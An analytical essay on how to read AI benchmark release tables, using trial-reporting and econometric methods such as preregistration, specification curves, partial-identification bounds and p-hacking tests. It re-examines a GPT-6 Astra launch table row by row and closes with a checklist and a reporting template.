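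Anthropic's decision to drop 34 of the 200 ProgramBench tasks was more like a rule about which patients may enter a trial. The fault was in the tasks' tests, not in any model's performance. Vetto's *ProgramBench Vetted*, which introduces a revised version of the benchmark, explains that a model resolves a task only if its program passes every test. In the 34 dropped tasks, the original program fails its own tests, so even a perfect copy would fail. If all 200 tasks counted, no model could score above 83%.

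Dropping the 34 tasks without working tests is reasonable, but the score then covers only the remaining 166. A model that resolves 83 of those scores 50%, or 41.5% if the dropped tasks count as failures. Readers can't compare the 50% with a rival model's score on all 200 tasks.

A score can also cover every task and still be weak evidence about the named model. A chart in *Claude's Benchmark Problems* gives Fable 5 a fallback rate of 100% on ProgramBench, so Opus 4.8 had a part in every result. A flow diagram would show no trials that Fable 5 completed alone.

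### Where the analogy with medicine fails

Advance registration is easier to fake for benchmarks than for drug trials, because a five-year trial is hard to run in secret and register after seeing the result. A lab can run many benchmarks overnight, so it could try 40, register the ten it won and run those again. The second run would look like a confirmed prediction, but it would use the same test items, so most of the model's luck in which items suited it would carry over.

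A standing list is harder to game. A lab could commit to the same benchmarks and settings for every release over the next year, before it knows how its next model will perform. It could also register tests whose questions don't exist yet, such as a future month's problems from MathArena. Outsiders can often repeat inexpensive tests soon after a launch, which is an advantage over medical trials, so replication can provide some of the protection that medicine gets from registration.

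Unlike a drug, which normally keeps its formula after a trial, a hosted model can change within weeks. A new classifier lowered Claude Fable 5's score on APEX-SWE, but Mercor still ranked the model first, 11.2 points ahead of Claude Sonnet 5. A plan for testing a model would have to specify the safeguards as well as the model, and which later changes would require a new test.

Intention-to-treat analysis preserves the balance that random assignment creates between groups. A benchmark comparison has no such groups because every model is tested on the same items. It is closer to a crossover trial, in which each patient receives both treatments in turn. Hopewell and colleagues list separate CONSORT extensions for crossover trials and for trials that assign whole clusters of people, which suit benchmarks better than the main checklist does. Exclusions can still bias a model's score, since safeguards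 block some kinds of items far more often than others. To keep a comparison fair, a tester has to exclude the same items for every model.

CONSORT also asks researchers to say where others can get the data from individual participants. A lab's plan doesn't need to include the test questions, which could contaminate future models if published. The lab could instead publish the number and type of items and a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from the test file. The hash reveals nothing useful about the questions, but anyone who later sees the file can use it to confirm that the file hasn't changed. A lab that wants to keep an unreleased model secret could file a dated plan privately and publish it on launch day.

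### Adaptations for AI

Medical researchers have extended CONSORT to AI, but mainly for trials that test AI as a treatment. CONSORT-AI, published in 2020, adds 14 items, under which researchers should state which version of the system they used, explain how they handled poor or missing input data, and analyse the system's errors. TRIPOD-LLM, a 2025 checklist, covers studies of language models in healthcare, including studies without patients. Neither was designed for a table of coding scores. STREAM is closer to what labs publish, but it covers only chemical and biological tests.

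Machine-learning researchers have experimented with registration too. NeurIPS hosted workshops in 2020 and 2021 where reviewers assessed study plans before the results were known. OpenAI's Astra post doesn't mention any plan published before testing.

The trial of AI help for biology novices by Hong and colleagues shows how preregistration can affect a claim about AI risk. The preregistered main outcome showed no significant difference. If no main outcome had been declared in advance, the headline could have been the significant result for cell culture among regular attenders, or the later analysis in which AI probably helped.

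## What econometric reporting standards would change

Medical researchers limit selective reporting by registering a plan before they collect data. Preregistration works less well in economics, because economists often study existing data on wages, prices or crime. They can analyse the same data many times and publish only one result, much as a lab can rerun a benchmark that is cheap to run before a launch. Economists have therefore developed ways to show how much a result depends on the analyst's choices.

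### Leamer's critique

Leamer (1983), in *Let's Take the Con out of Econometrics*, described economists fitting many statistical models, "perhaps thousands", and reporting the ones they liked. Choosing models this way makes the usual standard errors meaningless.

Leamer's example was the effect of executions on murder rates in 44 US states in 1950. An analysis with all the available variables implied that each execution prevented 13 murders, with a standard error of 7. Leamer then calculated the range of estimates that researchers with different views could get by dropping or combining the variables they considered doubtful.

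| Variables the researcher always keeps | Murders prevented per execution |
|---|---|
| Punishment | 0.9 to 22.6 |
| Punishment and economic conditions | 10.2 to 15.9 |
| Probability of execution | −1.9 to 28.7 |
| Economic conditions | −12.4 to 25.6 |
| Economic and social conditions | −4.1 to 17.3 |

A negative number means that executions increase murders. Three of the five ranges include both positive and negative numbers, and Leamer concluded that the evidence was too fragile to believe. He wanted researchers to report which assumptions lead to which conclusions.

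### Specification curves

Leamer's ranges cover every linear combination of the doubtful variables, including some that no researcher would choose. Simonsohn, Simmons and Nelson (2015), in *Specification Curve*, proposed a more selective method. The researcher lists all the analyses that are justified, statistically valid and not near-duplicates. The researcher then runs them, plots the results in order of size with the choices behind each one, and tests the results jointly.

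In a hypothetical comparison of models A and B, the tester might consider two harnesses (a common one or each lab's own), three effort settings (the highest, the default, or whichever makes the two models cost the same per task), two graders (the original or a repaired one) and two item lists (all items, or only those without known faults). That makes 2 × 3 × 2 × 2 = 24 setups. Each row of the table covers four of them, one for each combination of grader and item list.

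| Harness | Effort | A's lead, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Each lab's own | Highest | 4.5 to 5.0 |
| Each lab's own | Default | 3.5 to 4.0 |
| Each lab's own | Same cost | 2.0 to 2.5 |
| Common | Highest | 1.5 to 2.0 |
| Common | Default | 0.5 to 1.0 |
| Common | Same cost | −1.0 to −0.5 |

The lab could then claim that A leads B in 20 of 24 defensible setups, by a median of 2 points, but trails when both models use the common harness at the same cost. A buyer who uses the common harness and compares models at equal cost should prefer B.

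A lead in 20 of 24 setups can't be read as a probability, because the setups all use the same items. Chance therefore tends to shift their results in the same direction, and one of two equally good models could lead in every setup by luck. A permutation test can check for this if the tester repeatedly swaps the two models' results on randomly chosen items, makes the same swaps in all 24 setups, and counts how often either model leads in at least 20.

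The count also depends on which setups the lab lists. If the lab left out the same-cost setting, A would lead in 16 of 16 setups, so the lab should publish the list before running the tests. Each model needs six runs instead of 24, because only changes to the harness or effort setting require new runs. The tester can apply both graders and both item lists to the same answers.

Yorke (2026) did something similar for AI graders in *Behind Aggregate Scores*. GPT-4.1 compared GPT-4.1 mini with o3-mini under eight sets of instructions, using the same answers to 500 prompts each time. A score above 50 means GPT-4.1 mini wins. It scored 53.0 to 53.9 in the four setups where the grader reasoned before its verdict, and 49.4 to 49.9 in the four where the grader gave only a verdict. Whether the grader reasons first therefore changes which model leads, though the lower scores are close to a tie. With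 the standard criteria, asking for only a verdict raised the share of tied prompts from 18.5% to 43.5%. That version also dropped other instructions, so the lack of reasoning may not explain the whole change.

Testers can disagree about which setups are defensible. Parupudi (2026), in *There Is No Neutral Harness*, tested 12 open-weight models on 3,679 multiple-choice questions in 26 setups, which differed in the order of the options, the prompt format and the way the harness read the model's answer. Gemma 4 31B scored from 31% to 89%, depending on the setup. Parupudi considers all 26 setups equally defensible, but a tester could argue that the one behind the 31% mostly measures a formatting problem, because guessing would score about 25%.

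Parupudi's 26 setups produced four different winners, but the ranking is less arbitrary than that sounds. Two models won 24 of the setups between them, with median leads of 181.5 and 98.5 questions. The other two won one setup each, by one question and three questions.

Some economists doubt that this kind of analysis is the main remedy. Angrist and Pischke (2010), in *The Credibility Revolution in Empirical Economics*, credit most of the progress since Leamer to better research design, such as real and natural experiments. For AI, better design would mean new test questions, matched conditions and outside testers. Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories Are Underdetermined*, objects that design-based studies often answer a narrower question than the one that matters. For example, a test on last month's mathematics problems reduces the risk that the questions leaked into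 the training data, but it is weak evidence of how well a model does office work.

### Bounds on a score

Economists use the term "identification problem" for uncertainty that would remain even with unlimited data. Benchmark contamination causes one, since adding test items doesn't remove the bias. In Manski's approach, called partial identification, researchers start with weak assumptions, calculate every answer they allow, and then add stronger assumptions to see how much the range narrows.

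The simplest case is missing results. In the earlier example, safeguards blocked 20 of 100 items and the model solved 72 of the other 80. If it had attempted all 100, its score would have been between 72% and 92%. Leaving out the blocked items gives 90%, which is correct only if the model would have done equally well on them.

Horowitz and Manski (1992), in *Identification and Robustness in the Presence of Errors in Data*, derived bounds for data that contain errors, which also work for leaked items. If a model scores s and at most a share λ of the items leaked, its score without leaks lies between s − λ and s + λ, within the limits of 0% and 100%. For a score of 90% and a maximum leak of 10%, the bounds depend on what else the reader assumes:

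| Assumptions | Score without leaks |
|---|---|
| At most 10% of items leaked | 80% to 100% |
| Also, a leak never makes the model do worse | 80% to 90% |
| Also, the leaked items are as hard for the model as the rest | 88.9% to 90% |

The 80% applies if the model solved all the leaked items and would have failed every one without the leak. In the last row, the lower end is (s − λ)/(1 − λ), the model's success rate on the clean items if it solved all the leaked ones. That range is narrow, but its extra assumption is doubtful because leaked items may be older or better known than the others. Stronger assumptions narrow the range but make the conclusion less credible, a trade-off Manski calls the "Law of Decreasing Credibility."

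These bounds apply to the benchmark's own items. For a larger pool of similar tasks, the reader also has to allow for chance in the choice of items. With 500 items, that widens the range from 80–90% to about 77–93%.

The bounds on two models' scores can still show which model is better. If A scores 90% and B scores 78%, with up to 10% of the items leaked to each, A's true score is at least 80% and B's is at most 78%, so A is better on these items. If B scores 85% instead, the bounds overlap and the order is uncertain. Leaks to B could only have raised B's score, so A's lead holds if it is larger than the share of items that could have leaked to A.

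A lab can report how many solutions would have to come from leaks to erase a model's lead, even if it doesn't know how many items leaked. If GPT-6 Astra's 10-point lead over Claude Fable 5.1 on FrontierMath is four problems, the lead disappears only if Astra solved at least four problems because they had leaked.

### When bounds are too wide

Bounds can be too wide to guide a decision, which is the usual objection to them. According to Manski, the statistician William Cochran helped propose a worst-case analysis of missing survey answers in 1954 but later found its bounds on the error too wide to be useful. A 10% leak of test questions would likewise leave most close comparisons between models undecided. Manski replies that researchers should accept wide bounds when the data and credible assumptions don't support a stronger conclusion.

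Buyers can choose between models by minimax regret, which means picking the option whose largest possible loss relative to the alternative is smallest. Suppose A's true score is between 80% and 90%, while B scores 86% and was trained before the questions existed, so none could have leaked. A could be up to 6 points worse than B, and B up to 4 points worse than A, so a buyer using this rule would choose B despite its lower published score. The rule doesn't account for how likely each outcome is, and a buyer with good evidence that few items leaked could reasonably choose A.

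Manski also criticises the use of significance tests to make decisions. Researchers typically accept a 5% risk of a false alarm but a 10% to 20% risk of missing a real improvement, and he sees no reason why someone choosing a treatment should weigh the errors that way. A buyer who can switch models at no cost may sensibly choose the higher-scoring one even if its lead isn't significant. A lab that claims to have the best model needs stronger evidence, because it is making a factual claim.

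### Bunching and missing results

Researchers have an incentive to get p-values below 0.05, and published results show signs that they act on it. In *Star Wars*, Brodeur, Lé and colleagues (2016) analysed 50,000 tests from three leading economics journals. They found too few p-values between 0.10 and 0.25 and too many just below 0.05. They attribute the excess, which made up 10% to 20% of the marginally significant results, to researchers choosing analyses that reached significance.

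A caliper test checks for manipulation by counting the results in narrow bands just above and just below the significance threshold. Without manipulation, the two counts should be about equal. *Methods Matter* (Brodeur, Cook and Heyes, 2020) applied several such methods to over 21,000 tests from 25 journals and found that the problem varied greatly by research method and did not improve over time.

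Rounding in published results can create false evidence of manipulation. A published effect of 0.02 with a standard error of 0.01 has a ratio of exactly 2, just above the 5% significance threshold of 1.96, but the unrounded ratio could fall on either side. In a comment on *Methods Matter*, Kranz and Pütz corrected for rounding and found that the evidence of manipulation at the 5% level disappeared for one of the methods, difference-in-differences, which compares changes over time between groups.

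Release tables contain no p-values, so results can't bunch at a significance threshold. Even when p-values are reported, selection can leave no bunching. *When is p-hacking detectable?* (2025) shows that researchers who try again only after missing the threshold always leave a detectable jump there. *The Power of Tests for Detecting p-Hacking* (2022) finds that picking the smallest p-value from several analyses is much harder to detect because it shifts the whole distribution. OpenAI's practice of reporting the maximum score at any effort setting resembles picking the smallest p-value, since it can raise a score whether or not the model was already ahead.

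The natural threshold in a release table is a lead of zero, so a reader could pool a lab's launches and count the narrow wins and losses. If ten rows were within 1 point, nine wins and one loss would have a p-value of about 0.02. But such a test needs many close results. In *Publication bias and p-hacking in the effect of COVID-19 on learning* (2026), only three estimates fell within the standard band around the significance threshold.

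One can also ask how much hidden selection a lead could withstand. *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?* (2026) examined 394 leads between neighbouring models from different providers. The median lead was 0.17 standard errors, and 95% were no larger than 0.78. If all the models' errors are equally correlated, a provider that tested five equally good versions and published the best would lead an equally good rival with one version by about 0.8 standard errors on average. Versions of one model probably make errors more similar to each other's than to a rival's, which would reduce this advantage. Still, almost none of the 394 leads would be significant even without hidden selection.

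Outside testers can also run the benchmarks that a lab left out. If the model does much worse against its rivals on those than on the published ones, selective reporting is a likely explanation.

### Replication packages

Economists have found that even at journals with data policies, the data and code for most papers are missing or fail to reproduce the published results. The American Economic Association (AEA) appointed its first data editor, Lars Vilhuber, in 2018. His team runs authors' code and tells them how to improve their replication packages before publication. The package for *Methods Matter*, for example, has folders for code, data and the computing environment, plus instructions and a log of changes.

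Vilhuber, the AEA Data Editor, says his team has written 4,470 reports on about 2,791 manuscripts, so at least 1,600 reports were repeat checks. The team handles about 400 articles a year. Undergraduates do most of the checking after about 20 hours of training, so the work doesn't require senior economists. Vilhuber still expects budget cuts.

A lab that keeps its model closed can't include it in a replication package, but it can publish item-level results so that others can recompute its scores. Parupudi released the result for every model, question and setup, and anyone can regenerate all the paper's numbers on an ordinary processor in about ten seconds.

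To check the results themselves, outsiders need to rerun the evaluation on the same model version. Yorke used a date-stamped version of GPT-4.1 and published the grader's raw output. Even so, when Yorke repeated the default setup on the same day at temperature zero, the winner changed, or a tie appeared or disappeared, on 21.2% of prompts, though the overall score moved by only about a point. A rerun should therefore match the published average within normal variation, but it need not reproduce every answer.

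The harness has to stay fixed too. *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves* (2026) scored papers on five kinds of disclosure. The agent benchmarks averaged 0.38 out of 1, compared with 0.66 for older kinds of benchmark. None gave the cost of a run, and none fully specified its harness, mainly because the papers identified the test environment by a label whose contents can change. The audit was a small pilot, and its authors aren't certain they chose the right five categories.

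The public archive run by Batzner and colleagues already does some of a data editor's work. Each record can show whether the developer or an outsider ran the test. The archive keeps conflicting scores side by side, and contributors can't alter an accepted record without an explicit correction. But its automatic checks cover only a record's format, not whether its score is right.

For expensive agent tests such as ARC-AGI-3, full reruns would cost far more than the AEA's checks. A data editor for AI could instead recompute every score from the item-level results and rerun a random sample of items. Rerunning 100 of 500 tasks would cost about a fifth as much as a full run, and comparing the results with the lab's records would expose large discrepancies but not a 1-point error.

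Reproducing a result doesn't show that the analysis was chosen fairly. A lab could publish a working replication package for the one setup in which its model wins, so the package should also include results from the other setups it tried.

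## One launch table re-read row by row

OpenAI opened its September 2026 launch post by calling GPT-6 Astra "the world's most intelligent and aligned model". It also claimed that Astra was the best model for software engineering to date and had set new records in mathematics and science. The table in the same post undercuts the first claim by listing three Claude models above Astra on Artificial Analysis' general Intelligence Index. Claude Fable 5.1 leads with 65.7, compared with 61.2 for Astra.

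Nine capability rows allow a fair test of the other claims. The comparison in each row is with the highest-scoring model from another company. This is slightly harsh on Astra, because which rival scores highest depends partly on luck.

### Each gap against chance

| Benchmark | Items | GPT-6 Astra | Best rival | Gap, in points | 95% margin for the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2) | 41 | 97.6% | Claude Fable 5 and 5.1, 87.8% | +9.8 | 11 |
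| Terminal-Bench-Science 0.1 | 70 | 64.6% | Claude Fable 5.1, 52.6% | +12.0 | 9.7 to 12.5 |
| AutomationBench | 657 | 41.4% | Claude Fable 5.1, 31.4% | +10.0 | 5.2 |
| Humanity's Last Exam, with tools | 2,500 | 57.2% | Claude Fable 5.1, 65.0% | −7.8 | 2.7 |
| GPQA Diamond | 198 | 96.0% | Gemini 3.8 Flash, 95.3% | +0.7 | 4.0 |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 66 | 57.9% | Claude Fable 5.1, 55.8% | +2.1 | 17 |
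| DeepSWE v1.1 | 113 | 74.1% | Gemini 3.8 Flash, 73.8% | +0.3 | 11 |
| FrontierCode 1.1 Main | 100 | 53.3% | Claude Fable 5, 53.5% | −0.2 | 14 |
| Internal Database Migration Tasks | Not given | 63.9% | Claude Fable 5.1, 57.8% | +6.1 | Unknown |

OpenAI gives none of these item counts. Most come from the benchmarks' makers, including Terminal-Bench for the science test and Zapier's *AutomationBench AI benchmark leaderboard* for the office-workflow test. The count for Humanity's Last Exam is in *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026), the *Nature* paper by the Center for AI Safety, Scale AI and their contributors. The count of 198 questions for GPQA Diamond comes from a tracker's page titled *Humanity’s Last Exam*.

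For two scores p₁ and p₂ on n items, the margin is

1.96 × √((p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)) / n)

This calculation counts each item once and treats the two models' errors as unrelated, so the margin is usually too wide. For Terminal-Bench-Science, the margin instead uses, for both models, the standard error Anthropic published for its own scores, which is 3.5 to 4.5 points.

Only AutomationBench and Humanity's Last Exam have gaps clearly larger than the margin. Both gaps would remain significant after Holm's correction for all 27 rows that include another company's model.

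### The verdicts

| Verdict | Benchmark | Claim in the post | Known differences in setup | Claim the evidence supports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stands | Terminal-Bench-Science | New records in science | Different testers for the two models' scores | Astra leads Fable 5.1, by an amount that depends on the tester |
| Stands, as a loss | Humanity's Last Exam | None specific to this row | Tools, blocked sites and grader known only for Claude | Astra trails Fable 5.1 |
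| Needs rewording | AutomationBench | State of the art in professional work | Opus 5 helped Fable 5.1 on 260 tasks | Astra beats Fable 5.1 and Opus 5 working together |
| Needs rewording | FrontierMath Tier 4 | Astra "saturates" the test | Harnesses may differ, and OpenAI has access to some problems | Astra solved 40 of 41 problems, but its lead over Fable isn't significant |
| Needs rewording | GPQA Diamond | New records in science | Treatment of Claude's refusals not given | Astra and Gemini 3.8 Flash are level |
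| Needs rewording | Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Best model for software engineering | Safeguards lowered Fable 5.1's score | Astra and Fable 5.1 are too close to separate |
| Needs rewording | DeepSWE | Best model for software engineering | Source of Astra's score not given | Astra, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Opus 5 are level |
| Can't be judged | FrontierCode Main | Best model for software engineering | Extra instructions for Astra | None about the order of the models |
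| Can't be judged | Internal Database Migration Tasks | Best model for software engineering | Not published | None about the order of the models |

### FrontierMath: a lead of four problems

The 97.6% is probably the most quoted score in the post after ARC-AGI-3. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* confirms that the set has 43 problems, two of them public, and that Epoch AI's scores cover the 41 private ones. Forty correct answers out of 41 is 97.6%, and 36 is 87.8%. Claude Opus 5's 73.2% matches 30 correct answers, and GPT-5.6 Sol's 83.0% is a tenth of a point above the 82.9% for 34.

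In the pairing that suits OpenAI best, Fable 5.1 also failed the one problem that Astra missed. Astra then solved four problems that Fable didn't, and Fable solved none that Astra didn't. If the models were equally good, the probability of a split that uneven in either direction would be

2 × 0.5⁴ = 0.125

In the only other possible pairing, Fable solved the problem that Astra missed, which makes the split five to one and the p-value 0.22. Neither pairing gives a significant result. The large-sample version of McNemar's test gives a p-value of 0.046 for the best case, but it isn't reliable with only four disagreements.

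Even a perfect score of 41 would not have been significantly better than Fable's 36. The two models would have differed on five problems, all in favor of the perfect scorer, which gives an exact p-value of 0.0625. The benchmark is now too easy to separate the best models, so a lab that wants to show a lead in mathematics needs more problems or harder ones.

Astra's lead over Opus 5, by contrast, is significant whichever problems they missed (p = 0.002 or 0.006). Its six-problem gain over GPT-5.6 Sol is significant only if Sol also failed the problem that Astra missed (p = 0.031, otherwise 0.070). Astra may well be better at mathematics than Fable 5.1, but this test alone can't establish that. Epoch AI's Jaeho Lee, looking at several benchmarks together, also put Astra ahead in mathematics.

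The test conditions may have differed too. The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems* reports that Epoch AI ran Fable 5 in its standard harness at maximum effort and got 88%, which matches OpenAI's 87.8%. That harness stops a model after a million tokens. OpenAI ran its own models and doesn't say what limits applied.

OpenAI also paid for FrontierMath's development and has exclusive access to part of it. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*, a post about the previous version, says OpenAI had 28 of the 48 problems with their solutions, and Epoch AI held out the other 20. Epoch AI has since removed seven problems. If the arrangement is otherwise unchanged, the current 41 include between 13 and 20 problems that OpenAI has never had, depending on which seven were removed.

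Astra missed only one problem, so it solved at least 12 of the 13 held-out problems, or 19 of the 20. OpenAI's access to the other problems can't explain that high score. It could still explain Astra's lead over Fable, because the four problems that separate them might all be ones OpenAI has. Epoch AI could settle this by publishing both models' scores on the held-out problems.

### The software engineering headline

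OpenAI's table has six coding rows, and the largest lead over the best rival on any of the five outside tests is 2.1 points.

That lead, on Terminal-Bench 4.0, amounts to about one and a half tasks out of 66 and depends on which Claude product is in the table. Anthropic had reported two days earlier that Claude Mythos 5.1, the version with fewer safeguards, scored 60.9%, 3 points above Astra. OpenAI used Mythos scores in the Fable columns of two other rows, but not here. Using Fable's score is defensible because most customers can't buy Mythos, but the lead is then over a product with its safeguards on, so it is weaker evidence about the underlying model.

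On DeepSWE, the lead over Google's model is 0.3 points, and Opus 5 is another 0.1 points behind. According to Epoch AI, the benchmark's leaderboard runs all 113 tasks four times for each configuration, or 452 attempts, so 0.3 points is between one and two attempts. *DeepSWE Benchmark updated with GLM 5.2 and updated results for other models*, a post by theanonymousone, includes a copy of the June leaderboard with ranges of plus or minus 4 points for Fable 5 and 6 points for GPT-5.5.

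The DeepSWE comparison may be better controlled than most. LLM Reference traces Gemini's 73.8% to the benchmark maker's leaderboard, where every current entry uses the same harness. If Astra's score also comes from that leaderboard, the two models tied using the same harness.

FrontierCode is harder to interpret. Cognition's *Introducing FrontierCode* describes the Main set as the 100 hardest of 150 tasks, graded on criteria a maintainer of the software would apply before accepting a change. A solution that fails any essential criterion gets zero. The results are rubric scores averaged over five runs, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*, so 53.3% doesn't mean Astra passed 53.3% of the tasks.

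For this test, OpenAI used a developer message to instruct Astra to avoid unrelated cleanup, follow the project's conventions and produce "clean, mergeable code". These instructions are close to what the benchmark grades. Anthropic found that Fable 5.1 lost points at high effort because it made small, unrequested changes in other files. A brevity instruction reduced these changes, but Anthropic reported scores without that instruction.

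OpenAI says that the message resembles one in Codex, its coding product, and that it didn't optimize the wording for the test. That's a reasonable defence if the claim is about Codex, but it doesn't make the comparison with Claude fair. Without Astra's score under the standard prompt, readers can't tell how much the message changed the result. Even with the message, Astra trails Fable 5 by 0.2 points on Main and 0.4 on Extended, the full set of 150. The two rows shouldn't count as separate results, since Main makes up two-thirds of Extended.

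The fifth outside row is Artificial Analysis' Coding Agent Index, where Opus 5 leads Astra by 1.1 points.

That leaves OpenAI's internal test of database migration, where Astra leads by 6.1 points. For a lead of that size to be significant, the test would need about 490 tasks if the two models' errors were unrelated, and fewer if the models tend to fail the same tasks. OpenAI doesn't say how many tasks the test has, so outsiders can't check whether the only sizeable coding lead in the table is significant.

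The rows do support a version of the headline in which GPT-6 Astra is level with the best Claude and Gemini models on public coding benchmarks.

### One science lead, two sizes

Astra's 12-point lead on Terminal-Bench-Science is between 1.9 and 2.4 standard errors if both models have the error that Anthropic published for Claude, which gives a p-value between 0.015 and 0.06. This calculation treats the two models' scores as independent. If their scores on individual tasks had a correlation of only 0.1, the lead would be significant at the 0.05 level in a paired test, even with the larger error. The correlation is usually higher than that because models tend to fail the same tasks.

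The public leaderboard for Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench-Science* shows a much larger lead of 28 points, with Astra at 68.1% and Fable 5.1 at 40.0%. Anthropic later printed the same 68.1% for Astra, which probably explains why the two labs' tables disagree about its score. Snorkel AI prints ranges of 3.2 and 3.4 points without defining them. They match one standard error for 210 independent attempts (70 tasks, three attempts each), so they're too narrow for a claim about scientific work in general. But the lead is still larger than the margin of about 22 points that results from counting each task only once and assuming the worst possible correlation between the models' errors.

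Anthropic measured 52.6% for Fable 5.1, but the leaderboard lists 40.0%, though both used Claude Code at maximum effort. Variation between runs would produce a gap that large about once in a thousand times. For Opus 5 and Fable 5, their scores differ by no more than about 3 points.

Safeguards that block biology tasks can't be the whole explanation, because Fable 5.1 scores between 37% and 48% in every field on the leaderboard, and its 38.6% in the life sciences isn't the lowest.

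OpenAI's row takes its figures for Opus 5, Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol from the leaderboard and its figure for Fable 5.1 from Anthropic. Mixing the two sources made OpenAI's lead look smaller here. The claim that Astra leads holds with either source, but the 12-point figure isn't a precise measurement.

### AutomationBench and a rival with a helper

Chance can't explain the 10-point lead on AutomationBench, because the margin of error is 7.3 points even with the worst possible correlation between the models' errors. Zapier says scores also typically vary by no more than 1% between runs.

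The column heading is misleading because the 31.4% includes successes on tasks that Fable 5.1 didn't complete alone. When its safety classifier blocked a step, Opus 5 completed that step and Fable continued. This happened on 260 of the 657 tasks. Zapier marks the entry as not directly comparable with others, but OpenAI's table omits this note.

A company choosing software for its office can ignore the distinction if it would get the same fallback, and Astra's lead still holds for that company. But the lead doesn't show that Astra is a better model than Fable 5.1. If the successes were spread evenly over the tasks, Fable completed only about 19% of the 657 without help, and it might have done better than Opus 5 on the steps the classifier blocked.

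The neighbouring column, for the older Fable 5, follows a different rule. Anthropic notes that this model scored zero on AutomationBench tasks where safeguards intervened, so some of the rise from its 17.4% to Fable 5.1's 31.4% comes from the change in how the tester handled refusals.

OpenAI lists Fable 5 at 92.6% on GPQA Diamond, far above its score without a fallback in *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*. In this row too, another model or a version of Fable with fewer safeguards probably answered the questions that Fable 5 refuses.

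### The loss on Humanity's Last Exam

Astra scores 7.8 points below Fable 5.1 on the benchmark with the most questions, and the margin of error is only 2.7 points. OpenAI deserves some credit for including the row.

Anthropic describes Claude's tools, the blocked sites and the grader (Claude Opus 4.6), but OpenAI doesn't describe Astra's tools or grader. Better tools alone are unlikely to explain the gap, because Fable 5.1 scored 60.9% without tools, 3.7 points higher than Astra scored with them.

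Other parts of the setup could matter more. Artificial Analysis measured 53% for Fable 5, which refused 9% of the questions, while Anthropic reports 57.8% without tools and 63.8% with them. A difference of 5 points or more between testers would account for much of Astra's deficit. Astra loses on the published figures, but the size of the loss is uncertain. The row also has no score for GPT-5.6 Sol, so readers can't tell whether Astra improved on it.

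### Gains over GPT-5.6 Sol

OpenAI's claims to have improved on its previous model are much better supported than its claims to lead. Astra gained 20.6 points on Terminal-Bench 4.0 (cautious margin 17), 42.2 on Terminal-Bench-Science (margin 15) and 23.3 on AutomationBench (margin 5), so all three gains exceed their margins.

The gains of 1.4 points on DeepSWE and on GPQA Diamond don't. Astra scored 5.8 points above Sol on FrontierCode Main, but OpenAI attaches the note about the developer message only to Astra's scores, so some of that gain may come from the instructions.

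### A checklist for any release table

1. Find the number of items and convert the lead into items. If each model had one trial per item, a lead of four items or fewer isn't significant, however many points it is.
2. Calculate the margin with the formula above. If the lead is smaller, ask for item-level results before believing it.
3. Find out who produced each score. An outside tester who ran both models is better than two labs that each ran their own.
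4. Compare the harness, effort, tools, limits and instructions. If only one model got extra help, don't rank them on that row.
5. Ask what happened when a model refused, and which model answered instead.
6. Check who could have seen the questions, including any lab that paid for the benchmark.
7. Count overlapping rows once, and see how much of the headline rests on the lab's internal tests.
8. Compare the headline with the whole table. One close win on 66 tasks doesn't make a model the best at software engineering.

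### How to report a lead

A lab that has both models' results on every item can put nearly everything a reader needs into one sentence:

> [Model A] scored [gap] points higher than [model B] on [benchmark and version] (95% interval [low] to [high], paired by item), with [number] items and [number] trials per item. [Tester] ran both models in [harness] at [effort], counted refusals as [rule], and compared them on [number] benchmarks in all.

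For AutomationBench, the public figures are enough for a shorter version:

On AutomationBench's 657 private tasks, GPT-6 Astra scored 10 points higher than Claude Fable 5.1 with Claude Opus 5 as its fallback. The unpaired 95% interval for the difference is about 5 to 15 points. This was one of 27 comparisons with other companies' models.
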